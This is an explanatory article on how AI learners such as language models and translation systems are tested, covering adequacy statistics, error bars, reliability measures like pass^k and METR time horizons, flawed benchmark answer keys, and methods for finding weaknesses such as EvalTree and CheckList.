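# Testing AI Learners: Adequate Performance, Weaknesses, and Understanding of Concepts

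## What it means to test a learner, and what tests are for

In artificial intelligence, a learner is a system whose knowledge and behaviour change through experience or training. Examples include a chess program that improves by playing against itself and a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learns to use language from a very large amount of text. People do not write a learner's knowledge into it line by line, so even its makers cannot simply look up what it knows. The usual way to find out is to give it tasks and watch what it does.

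*The Pedagogical Pentagon* (Bieger, Thórisson and Steunebrink, 2017), a proposal for a science of teaching machines, provides a useful vocabulary for testing. On its account, a teacher trains a learner to give it knowledge and tests the learner to get information about it. Both happen in a task-environment, which is a task together with the surroundings in which the learner carries it out. The task determines what counts as doing well and may come with instructions. The environment is the part of the world the learner deals with, including what can vary in it, how it starts out and how it changes. The task and environment belong together because the same task can be quite different in another environment. For example, translating a contract with a dictionary and a free afternoon is very different from translating it aloud in a courtroom.

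A single task-environment can train and test a learner at once, as a mock exam does. This saves time but can spoil the test, because a learner that has practised on the exam questions may only be remembering them.

### How developers train and test a language model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Developers collect and clean a very large body of text. During pre-training, the network takes a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable given the same text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training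 uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months.

Developers then adapt this general model for use through post-training. They train it further on examples from a particular field, or reward outputs that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they typically alternate between post-training and tests until the model meets their specifications. The teacher in the 2017 framework does roughly the same thing, testing the learner to decide how to train it.

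In an ordinary test the weights stay fixed. The evaluator puts in questions, collects outputs and scores them. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes three ways of scoring:

- A program does it. With multiple-choice questions the model often writes no answer at all: the program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "A", "B" and so on. With free answers, the program has to check the text that the model produces.
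- People do it. Experts give the best judgements, but they are slow and expensive.
- Another language model does it, as a stand-in for people, and then the score can be no better than the judge.

Because the weights stay fixed, a result belongs to one version of the learner. Developers keep updating models after release, so an earlier score may not describe the current system. *A Challenge Set for French --> English Machine Translation* (2018) reports results for Google Translate and DeepL on two dates, in October 2017 and January 2018, which is sensible for systems that their owners can change at any time. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues (2016) complained more broadly that most evaluators measure learners at a single moment, even though change is what sets learners apart from other machines.

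### Three kinds of property

A test can examine a learner's properties, which Bieger, Thórisson and Steunebrink sort into structure, knowledge and whatever emerges from these. One example of a learner is a system that translates court documents from English into French.

A learner's structural properties are the features of its design that stay roughly constant while it learns, such as the kinds of memory it has and how much they hold. The limit on how much text the system can take in at once is structural, because reading more law will not raise it. Niklaus, Merane and colleagues (2025), in *SwiLTra-Bench*, assembled more than 180,000 pairs of Swiss legal texts and their translations to compare translation systems. Two of the neural networks they used to score translations could handle no more than 512 tokens, so the researchers could not use them to score court press releases.

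Epistemic properties are features of what the learner has acquired. In the 2017 framework, they include beliefs, skills and priorities. For the translation system, the obvious example is its vocabulary, meaning the legal terms it has learned to render in French. Engineers also use "vocabulary" for the fixed list of tokens a model works with, which would be a structural property. The line between a system's core and its knowledge can be blurry, as Bieger and colleagues admitted in 2016. Priorities are easier to overlook. *Towards English* (2026), a study of legal translation from English into Mizo, examined 230 passages containing legal terms. In 50 of them, the system kept an English word such as "evidence" where the human translator had used a Mizo one. In 19, it made the opposite mistake and replaced a word like "affidavit" that the translator had kept. The system may have lacked the Mizo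 words, or it may have had them and leaned towards English anyway. The counts are consistent with both explanations, which would call for different remedies.

Performance, adaptivity, robustness, and understanding are emergent properties, which arise when a system's design and knowledge are applied to a task. The system's accuracy on legal texts is an example. The 2016 paper writes performance as P(X, A, K), where X is the task, A is the system with its constant features, and K is the knowledge it has at the time. A score is a value of P and depends on all three, so a system with a large capacity and little legal knowledge can get the same score as one with a smaller capacity and more legal knowledge. To learn about A or K, an evaluator has to vary one of the three and hold the other two constant.

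A model's accuracy score can also vary between types of legal text. In the Swiss comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, scored 88.7 on headnotes (official summaries of court decisions), 85.7 on laws and 60.8 on press releases. Another language model, GPT-4o, did the grading. Press releases are longer, so the drop may come partly from the grader.

### Looking from outside and looking inside

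In black-box testing, the evaluator sees only the system's inputs and outputs. In white-box testing, the evaluator also examines its internals, such as the source code, memory, weights and separate modules. An engineer with the design documents can look up the translation system's memory limit, while an evaluator without inside access can find it by feeding the system longer and longer judgments until the output breaks down.

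Bieger and colleagues prefer black-box tests for fair comparisons, particularly between machines and people, since evaluators don't look inside people. They find white-box tests more informative for debugging, locating weak points and judging understanding. In the Mizo puzzle, for example, an evaluator who can see the model's internal numbers could check how much probability it gave the Mizo word before choosing the English one. A close second place would be a hint, unavailable from the finished translation alone, that the model had learned the Mizo word and something else led to the English choice.

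How much access a tester has to a model usually depends on who the tester is. A developer can inspect the model's internals, while a customer of a commercial system can only enter text and read the replies. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download their weights, including people with bad intentions.

### Three purposes, and who has them

Bieger and colleagues name three purposes of testing. An evaluator may want to make sure that a learner performs well enough on some range of tasks, or to find its strengths and weaknesses. An evaluator may also want to check that the learner has understood a certain concept, so that people can trust it to use the concept correctly later, including in untested situations.

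People test a learner for different purposes. A user, such as the court's registrar, wants to know whether the translations are fit to publish. The system's designer wants to know what to repair. A teacher, who for a language model is whoever runs its training, wants to know how much it has learned and what it should practise next. An adversary looks for weaknesses to exploit. A litigant, for example, might look for a phrasing that the system reliably mistranslates in his favour. These roles overlap, since a careful designer also tests the system as an adversary would. Testers also differ in how much control they have, because evaluators in the lab can reset the system and repeat a trial at will, but a rival who meets it in use cannot.

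One good test can rarely serve all of these people, because they need to ask the system different questions.

The registrar needs a fair sample of the documents the court will publish, a score for each, and a minimum average score fixed in advance. The sample must also be new to the system. Niklaus and colleagues therefore held whole laws, headnotes and press releases out of the training set, so that no document was split between the training and test sets.

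That average is close to useless to the designer. *Towards English* measured quality with BLEU, a score for how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. BLEU was 34.05 on passages with abbreviations, 32.18 on those with names of statutes and only 19.71 on those with legal terms. A single overall score combines abbreviations, which are easy to copy, with the legal terms that a lawyer would worry about. Sentences chosen because the system is likely to mistranslate them are more useful to a designer. Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017), in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, built such a collection for English and French, with each sentence written by hand to test one structural difference between the languages. The percentage correct on such a set does not estimate everyday quality, and the 2018 follow-up for French into English presents the method as a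 supplement to average scores.

Testing whether a learner has a particular concept is narrower still. French has two verbs for "to know", *savoir* and *connaître*, and the choice depends on the grammar of what follows. "I know that she left" takes *savoir*; "I know this lawyer" takes *connaître*. Suppose a test of 1,000 sentences contains "know" ten times, and five of those require *connaître*. A system that always writes *savoir* would get five sentences wrong and lose half a percentage point, which nobody would notice from the total score. To find out whether the system has learned the distinction, an evaluator needs many sentences that differ in this respect but are otherwise mostly alike. Even a perfect result on those sentences would not show how well the system handles the rest of French. It would also not be enough to establish understanding in the sense of Bieger and colleagues, who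 also want the learner to predict, act on, explain and re-create the thing in question.

A poor result on any of these tests is hard to interpret, because the learner may lack the skill, have misread the instructions, or have been trying to do something else.

### Why no standard battery will do

Bieger and colleagues called it futile to search for a standard battery, a fixed collection of tests for every system. They argued that no such collection could measure everything for all systems, because researchers disagree about what features a learner should have and what it is for, and the uses are countless. A companion paper by the same group, *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016), argues that a universal battery would have to be one that every AI system can take and that tells any two of them apart, which it considers plainly impossible.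 Even if the field did settle on a battery, it would go out of date as systems improved, and builders would produce systems that specialize in passing it.

The claim that no test could suit all systems looks weaker than it did ten years ago, at least for language models, because evaluators can write out almost any task and give the same questions to hundreds of models. The prediction about ageing has held up well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes many common capability tests as outdated, narrow or compromised by questions that were in the training data, and concludes that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

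Instead of a battery of tests, the 2016 papers call for two theories. One, a task theory, would describe task-environments in measurable terms, so that an evaluator could compare them, break them into parts, estimate the time and energy they take, and build new ones to specification. The model is aeronautics, where an engineer who raises the wind speed in a simulation knows what has changed and what it means for the aircraft. An evaluator who replaces a statute with a headnote has no comparable knowledge. Thórisson and colleagues hope a task theory would let evaluators test two systems on different tasks, each in its "natural habitat", and still compare the results.

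A test theory would help an evaluator construct the task that answers a given question about a learner with the least effort, and would predict what kind of information a given task could provide. The 2016 paper on evaluation offers a rule of thumb in this direction: a good test task allows several different behaviours, and which one appears depends on the property being tested. For example, "I know this lawyer" is a good test sentence for translation systems, unlike a sentence that every system translates correctly.

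Thórisson and colleagues want a theory of tasks that leaves the learner's mind out entirely. That may well work for length or for the energy a task takes, but the Swiss results suggest how hard it will be for difficulty. Nearly all the leading systems in the comparison across text types did better on headnotes than on laws, while MADLAD-400, a model trained specifically for translation, did better on laws (85.1 against 80.5). Which kind of text is harder therefore depends on the system. The group's other paper acknowledges that difficulty emerges only in interaction with a learner, and difficulty is often what an evaluator most wants to control.

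Neither theory was available in 2016, and a mature one still seems a long way off. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a somewhat fragmented field in which comparisons often fail to compare like with like. It acknowledges that doing so may be exceedingly difficult because people tailor so many evaluations to one use. Much of the effort has gone into reporting instead. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) extracted 730 recommendations from 52 studies of good evaluation practice and found that they covered disclosure much more often than how to carry out a test.

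### How evaluators divide the work today

Bieger and colleagues wrote about what evaluation ought to be, whereas Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) set out to describe what evaluators do. Their *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* sorts more than 125 papers into six traditions, with a few papers counted under more than one.

| Tradition | Papers | What evaluators typically do |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | 72 (57%) | Give many systems the same fixed tasks and compare average scores |
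| Exploratory | 18 (14%) | Design tasks to test a hypothesis about how a system behaves |
| Construct-oriented | 15 (12%) | Infer an underlying ability from the pattern of answers |
| Evals | 13 (10%) | Search for unsafe behaviour, often by trying to provoke it |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | 10 (8%) | Seek guarantees or bounds on behaviour, as software engineers do |
| Real-world impact | 4 (3%) | Measure what happens when people use the system |

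The shares describe only this collection of papers. Burden and colleagues chose papers for variety and warn that benchmarking may be overrepresented. They also left out work on the internals of AI systems, so the table covers hardly any white-box testing.

Benchmarking, the largest tradition, does not fit the three purposes well. Benchmarks are mainly for comparing systems, and the best of five translation systems may still be unfit for use in a court. A benchmark can show that performance is good enough only if its tasks resemble the intended use and someone has said what level is enough. The two traditions that address this more directly, by seeking guarantees or by studying real use, are the smallest in the table. "Evals" are used to look for weaknesses, but failing to find any does not prove that a system is safe. The exploratory and construct-oriented papers come closest to testing what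 a system has understood.

The terminology doesn't make a test's purpose clear. Burden and colleagues point out that developers and regulators use the phrase "capability evaluations" when they want to know whether a system is safe to release, while companies adopting AI use it when they want to know whether a system can take over a task. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems commonly combine benchmarks with evals, but the survey found that evaluators otherwise seldom mix the traditions.

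## Testing whether performance is good enough

An adequacy test checks whether a learner's performance on a stated range of tasks reaches a stated level. The result is yes or no, with some chance of error. For example, a registrar who wants to publish machine translations of court documents needs this kind of test.

### From a range of tasks to a verdict

The registrar first has to specify which documents she means. "Court documents" is too vague to sample from. "Headnotes of civil judgments, from English into French" is better, because she can list last year's and has some reason to expect next year's to be similar. Bieger and colleagues think this kind of test suits tasks that don't require the learner to adapt and whose variation the evaluator knows well or can control. It is poorly suited to a general-purpose assistant, because nobody can list everything its users will ask for.

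She then draws a random sample from her list. She can use the calculations below to work out how far chance could have skewed her result, but only if the headnotes were chosen at random. If she cares especially about tax cases, and they make up a twentieth of the list, a random sample will contain too few to show much about performance on them. She would do better to treat tax cases as a separate range, with their own sample and required level.

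To score the translations, she needs a rule for what counts as a failure. She could count awkward sentences, or only mistakes that change the legal meaning. The same translations could fail half the time under one rule and almost never under the other. Bieger and colleagues also complain that evaluators concentrate on accuracy and neglect efficiency, such as speed and energy use. The registrar might care more about how long a lawyer spends correcting each translation than about how many errors it contains.

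The required level of performance depends on how much harm a mistake does and on what the court would do without the system, so statistics cannot determine it. A natural choice is the failure rate of the court's human translators, although she would have to measure that too. She should write the level down before she sees any results, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever level the system reached.

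She also has to decide how much risk of a wrong verdict she can accept, since a bad system will sometimes do well on the sample by chance.

### How many trials without a failure

The simplest rule is that the system passes only if it makes no mistakes at all. Let e be the failure rate that the registrar wants to rule out, and n the number of translations she checks. If the system fails on a fraction e of headnotes and the trials are independent, the chance that one translation is fine is 1 − e, and the chance that all n are fine is (1 − e)^n. She wants this chance of accepting a bad system to be no greater than some small number d:

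(1 − e)^n ≤ d

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − e) ≤ ln(d). Dividing by ln(1 − e), which is negative, turns the inequality round:

n ≥ ln(d) / ln(1 − e)

For e = 1% and d = 5%, the right-hand side is a little over 298, so she needs 299 translations without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed, d = 5% | Failure-free trials needed, d = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
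| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Cutting the risk d from 5% to 1% takes only about 50% more trials, but ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. When d = 5%, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate to be ruled out.

A system that fails on 1% or more of headnotes would get through 299 trials without a failure at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% probability of failing on fewer than 1% of headnotes. That probability also depends on what the registrar had reason to believe before the test.

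The test also fails many good systems. A system with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, gets through 299 trials without a mistake only 22% of the time. Even a system with a failure rate of 0.1% fails the test about one time in four. The registrar can pass more good systems by allowing a failure or two, but she then needs more trials. Allowing at most one failure in 473 trials gives the same protection against a 1% failure rate as allowing none in 299.

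She has to choose her rule before she starts. Suppose she checks 299 translations, finds one mistake, and carries on to 473 in the hope that the system will pass under the other rule. A system that fails on exactly 1% of headnotes now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. If the developer retrains the system after a failure, the count goes back to zero, because the new version has not passed any of the earlier trials.

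### Failures too rare to test for

A court can probably run 299 checks, but far more trials are needed when failures can kill people. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to self-driving cars, with each mile as a trial. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet of 55 cars had covered roughly 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

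That calculation assumes that the cars never kill anyone. If they sometimes do, and the developer wants to know the fatality rate to within 20%, the relative margin of error is about 1.96/√x, where x is the number of deaths. Setting this to 0.2 gives x ≈ 96. At the human fatality rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or around 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would have to drive even farther, because they would cause fewer deaths per mile. For injuries, Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could be enough, because human drivers cause about 70 times as many reported injuries as deaths.

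In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software that must have no more than one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy of such a program would run for more than 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. They assumed a constant failure rate and pointed out that a changing one would require even more testing. This makes it harder to test a system that keeps learning while people use it, because its failure rate can change.

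Having several separately written programs vote improves reliability less than it would if their failures were independent, because programmers tend to make the same mistakes. If three programs each failed independently on one input in a million, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. An evaluator could then test each program to a modest standard and multiply the failure rates. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would allow. At very low failure rates, nobody can check whether failures are independent. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, testers see no shared error in 100 years and conclude that the system is over 300 times more reliable than it is. Much the same objection applies to having one language model check another's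 translations, particularly if both learned from similar text.

Fast testing is a more promising solution for some AI systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that software that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to meet their standard, whereas software that receives one a day would need 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. A translation system that handles a few documents a day is closer to the second case, and an evaluator can run many copies of it at once. But someone still has to decide whether each output is correct. If that takes a lawyer 15 minutes per headnote, the 29,956 trials in the table would take almost 7,500 hours. Forecasting rare failures from more common ones could reduce this work, but it requires further assumptions.

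### Error bars on a score

Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions that a model gets right, so evaluators need to know how far that percentage could be off. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen collection. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole collection. The standard error says roughly how much this estimate would vary from one draw to another. For a score s on n independent questions marked right or wrong, it is

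√(s(1 − s)/n)

A system that gets 80 of 100 questions right has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 72% to 88%. If the required level is 75%, this system may well meet it, but the test is too small to show that it does. The same score on 1,000 questions gives an interval from 77.5% to 82.5%, which is enough to show that the system meets the requirement.

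This interval relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent draws roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the interval is unreliable when a test has few questions. For example, a model that gets 20 out of 20 has a standard error of zero, as if it were certain to keep answering every question correctly. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every level of accuracy as equally likely gives almost the same interval.

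The problem also affects imperfect scores. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of tests in which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained that accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. They accept the usual method for tests with thousands of questions, so they disagree with Miller less than their title suggests. But difficult tests are often small, because expert questions are expensive. FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, has around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. You can learn very little from a percentage score in one of those categories.

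Sometimes the required level is another system's performance. The registrar may be willing to replace her current translation software with anything that does at least as well. Miller recommends giving both systems the same questions and analyzing the difference between their scores on each one. Hard questions tend to be hard for both systems, so much of the variation cancels out, which reduces the variance by a third in his worked example. Even then, it takes about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, and many benchmarks have far fewer.

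### Why related questions count for less

All of these formulas assume that a model's answers are independent of each other, but questions often come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong. When Miller tested models from Anthropic, the company where he works, accounting for the groups made the standard error on DROP 3.05 times larger. Since precision grows with the square root of the number of questions, the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The standard error grew by a factor of 1.88 on a maths test that contains the same questions in several languages, and by only 1.10 on another reading test.

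According to a formula from survey statistics, putting questions in groups of m multiplies the variance of the score by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) applied the formula to a benchmark that generates variants of school maths problems from templates. For a small maths model, ρ was about 0.74. A test with ten variants from each of ten templates therefore has almost eight times the variance of a test with 100 unrelated problems, and is only about as precise as a test with 13. When Qiu drew such tests repeatedly, scores had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points, compared with 2.7 when all 100 problems came from different templates.

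The effect is much weaker when the items within each group are more varied. Qiu also looked at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Results within a project were only slightly correlated, with ρ typically around 0.03. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects provided only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole set.

Evaluators can adjust the error bars afterwards only if the test includes enough groups. If all 40 tasks come from a single project, the results don't show how much projects differ. In this case, one standard correction produced intervals that never contained the right answer in Qiu's trials. Qiu recommends estimating ρ beforehand from earlier results, which worked well for average scores. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction also fails on small tests, and they prefer a Bayesian model that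 includes the groups from the start.

Suppose the registrar checks 300 sentences from ten long judgments and finds no mistakes. If ρ were 0.1, the 300 sentences would give her only as much information as about 77 independent trials. That would rule out failure rates above roughly 4%, rather than the 1% she thought. She would learn much more by checking one sentence from each of 300 judgments, although her lawyers would have more to read.

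### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it usually picks each token partly at random. Evaluators can reduce this noise by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because more answers to the same questions give no information about other questions.

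An average success rate also doesn't show how reliably a system does each task, which a user may need to know. Imagine three systems that each succeed 90% of the time. The first has a 90% chance on every task, so it succeeds eight times in a row on 0.9^8, or 43%, of tasks. The second always succeeds on half the tasks and has an 80% chance on the rest, so it succeeds eight times in a row on (1 + 0.8^8)/2, or 58%, of tasks. The third always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the rest, so it succeeds eight times in a row on 90% of tasks. The third is the easiest to work with, provided that someone can find out which tasks not to give it.

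*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for AI agents in customer service, introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can test several versions of a program and keep one that works. But a customer who wants a refund gets one attempt, and a shop that handles the same request every day needs every attempt to succeed.

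To estimate pass^k, evaluators run each task n times and compute the share of possible sets of k runs that contain no failures. If an agent succeeds in nine runs out of ten, a set of eight runs leaves out two, and the failed run is one of those two 20% of the time. The task therefore scores 20%, which is averaged with the scores of the other tasks. Raising 0.9 to the eighth power would give 43%, but this method overstates reliability on average because it treats a rough estimate of the success rate as exact.

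*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, succeeded on 61% of retail tasks in *τ-bench* on a single attempt, but succeeded in all eight attempts on only 25%. That inconsistency would be alarming for a shop. But if the model had had a 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time, so it must have been quite dependable on some tasks and bad at others. A designer would treat that differently from random failure, and a shop could perhaps give the model only the tasks it does dependably.

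In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separate reliability from the success rate. Drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they ask whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it can handle small changes such as a rephrased request or a tool that stops responding, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how bad the consequences are when it does. They turn these questions into twelve measures. For example, if an agent succeeds on a task with frequency p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

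An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent by this formula, so the score alone is of no use to the registrar. The score is also slightly too high on average when evaluators make only a few attempts. In five attempts, an agent with a 50% chance of success cannot succeed exactly half the time, and its expected score is 0.2 when it should be 0.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability improved only a little over 24 months of releases, while accuracy improved much more. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and the choice to weight them equally is a matter of judgement. They leave safety out because one catastrophic action in a hundred would hardly change the average.

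Predictability may be the most useful of the four for deciding whether a system is good enough. A translation system that gets 90% of headnotes right could be adequate if it marked the doubtful ones for a lawyer, but useless if nothing distinguished its mistakes from its correct translations. The registrar would then need to test the system and the lawyer together.

### How METR fits a time horizon

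A percentage score applies only to a particular mix of tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tries to make results easier to interpret by relating them to how long the tasks take people. If a model has a 50% time horizon of five hours, it has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person five hours. The model may finish the task much faster or take longer.

METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. If t is the human time for a task, h the model's 50% horizon, and b how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, then

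chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Because of the logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from four to eight. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The chance is 80% when b(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals ln 4, or about 1.39. If the steepness b is 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of five hours has an 80% horizon of about one hour.

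Success rates fall more steeply with task length for some models than for others, so the choice of success rate can change which model looks better. In late 2025, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At 80%, the OpenAI model led with 32 minutes to Claude's 27. Claude's success rate fell more gradually as tasks got longer, so it did comparatively well on long tasks but failed more often than one might expect on short ones.

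Later models have much longer 50% horizons. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, but METR warned that its tasks were unsuitable for measuring longer horizons. It also described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

For most jobs, even 80% is a low standard. On the curve with a steepness of 0.6, the model with a five-hour horizon would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about a minute and a half. That is a long extrapolation, and confirming it would take hundreds of short tasks. A time horizon is also an average, so a 50% success rate on five-hour tasks may mean that the model always completes half of them, or that it completes each of them half the time. *Beyond pass@1* addresses this by measuring how pass^k changes as tasks get longer.

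### When the questions are wrong

Error bars account for an unlucky choice of questions, but not for mistakes in the answer key. Suppose a system answers a fraction p of questions correctly, and a fraction f of the questions have a wrong official answer. The marker will count correct answers to those questions as errors, so the measured score will be about p(1 − f). If p is 95% and f is 10%, the score will be about 85.5%, and a system that should pass a 90% threshold will fail. Adding more questions of the same quality makes the problem worse, because the error bars narrow around the wrong score.

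SWE-bench Verified had this problem. In each task, a model has to change a program so that it passes automatic tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed to solve, and reported that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, now rates the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. The faulty tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. If their tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The real ceiling is less definite because a solution can happen to match what the tests check for, and a model that saw the task during training is more likely to produce a match.

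The 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that models were failing. This is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it is likely to miss tests that are too lenient, since those would mostly be among the tasks that models pass. Such an audit therefore tends to find errors that make models look worse than they are.

FrontierMath needed even more repair than that. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, published a corrected version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest group now has 43 problems, down from 50, so one marking error changes a score by more than two percentage points. Scores on the old and new versions are not comparable unless someone reruns the earlier models or re-marks their answers.

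The registrar's lawyers will make mistakes too. If they recheck only the translations they marked as failures, some will turn out to be acceptable, and the score can only go up. They also need to recheck a random sample of the translations they passed, preferably without knowing which ones they had passed.

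## Finding weaknesses, as a designer and as an adversary

A registrar can stop testing once she has decided whether the translation system is good enough. The system's designer still needs to know which sentences it mistranslates and why, and an adversary wants to find a mistake he can cause whenever he likes.

### What an average hides

MATH is a benchmark of competition-style maths problems. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted its problems by the skill each one needs and scored GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on each group. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) cite a similar breakdown of MATH by Didolkar and colleagues (2024).

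| Who broke down the results | Problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Calculating combinations and arrangements | 75.1% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry | 49.1% |
| Didolkar and colleagues | Best topic | 74% |
| Didolkar and colleagues | All topics together | 54% |
| Didolkar and colleagues | Worst topic | 27% |

A weakness that few questions test barely lowers the average score, as with *savoir* and *connaître*. A new version of a model can even lose one skill and gain another while its average stays the same.

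### Grouping errors by skill

A designer with 50 failures can read and sort them all by hand. For larger tests, Zeng and colleagues automated the sorting with EvalTree, which takes a benchmark's questions and the model's score on each, and produces a short list of weaknesses in ordinary words.

A language model first describes the skill that each question needs, without mentioning the question's content. Another program turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar skills get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly splits the questions into smaller groups until each group contains one question. The result is a tree, with general skills near the root and specific ones near the tips. A language model then describes each branch by summarising the branches below it.

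EvalTree looks for weaknesses from the root down. At each branch, it uses a statistical test to check whether the model's accuracy is clearly below a level the user chose. It lists the branch as a weakness only if accuracy is also clearly below that level on all of the larger sub-branches. For example, a model might do badly on algebra overall only because it is bad at abstract algebra, while being fine at arithmetic. Reporting "algebra" would mislead the designer, so EvalTree goes one level further down.

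Zeng and colleagues tested EvalTree in two ways that matter to a designer. First, they simulated results for a model with ten known weaknesses, and EvalTree mostly identified those weaknesses better than two earlier methods did. Second, they used EvalTree's list of weaknesses to choose practice problems for a real model, Llama 3.1 8B. These problems raised its accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as the same number of general math problems did. This result, which Zeng and colleagues call a proof of concept, is good evidence that the weaknesses were real, since training on falsely identified ones should not have helped more than general practice.

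A long list of groups will always contain some that look weak by chance. If a model's true accuracy were exactly at the chosen level in every group, 200 separate tests with a 5% error rate would flag about ten groups. The rule about sub-branches removes some of these, but Zeng and colleagues do not otherwise correct for the number of tests and leave the user to set a lower error rate. Before spending money on a repair, a designer should test the model on new questions that require the suspect skill.

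An apparent weakness may also be a fault in the test. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In one group of conversations, small models such as Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4. This was largely because many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

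### Changing one thing at a time

Sorting a learner's errors can reveal only the weaknesses that the existing questions touch. A designer who suspects a weakness can write new questions to test for it. CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, made this systematic for language software, borrowing methods engineers use to test ordinary programs.

The tester lists abilities the system should have, such as handling negation or names, and writes templates that generate many sentences for each. Some tests are short, simple cases with known answers. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not matter. If the tester replaces Geneva with Lausanne in a headnote, only the name of the city should change in the French. In a directional test, the change should have a particular effect. For example, adding "not" to the English should make the French negative. The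 tester then calculates a failure rate for each ability.

Invariance tests take little effort because the tester only compares two outputs and doesn't need to know the right translation. But the tester has to be right about what should change. Replacing "Marie left" with "Paul left" should change the French verb as well as the name, from *est partie* to *est parti*, and a tester who expected only the name to change would record the correct translation as a failure.

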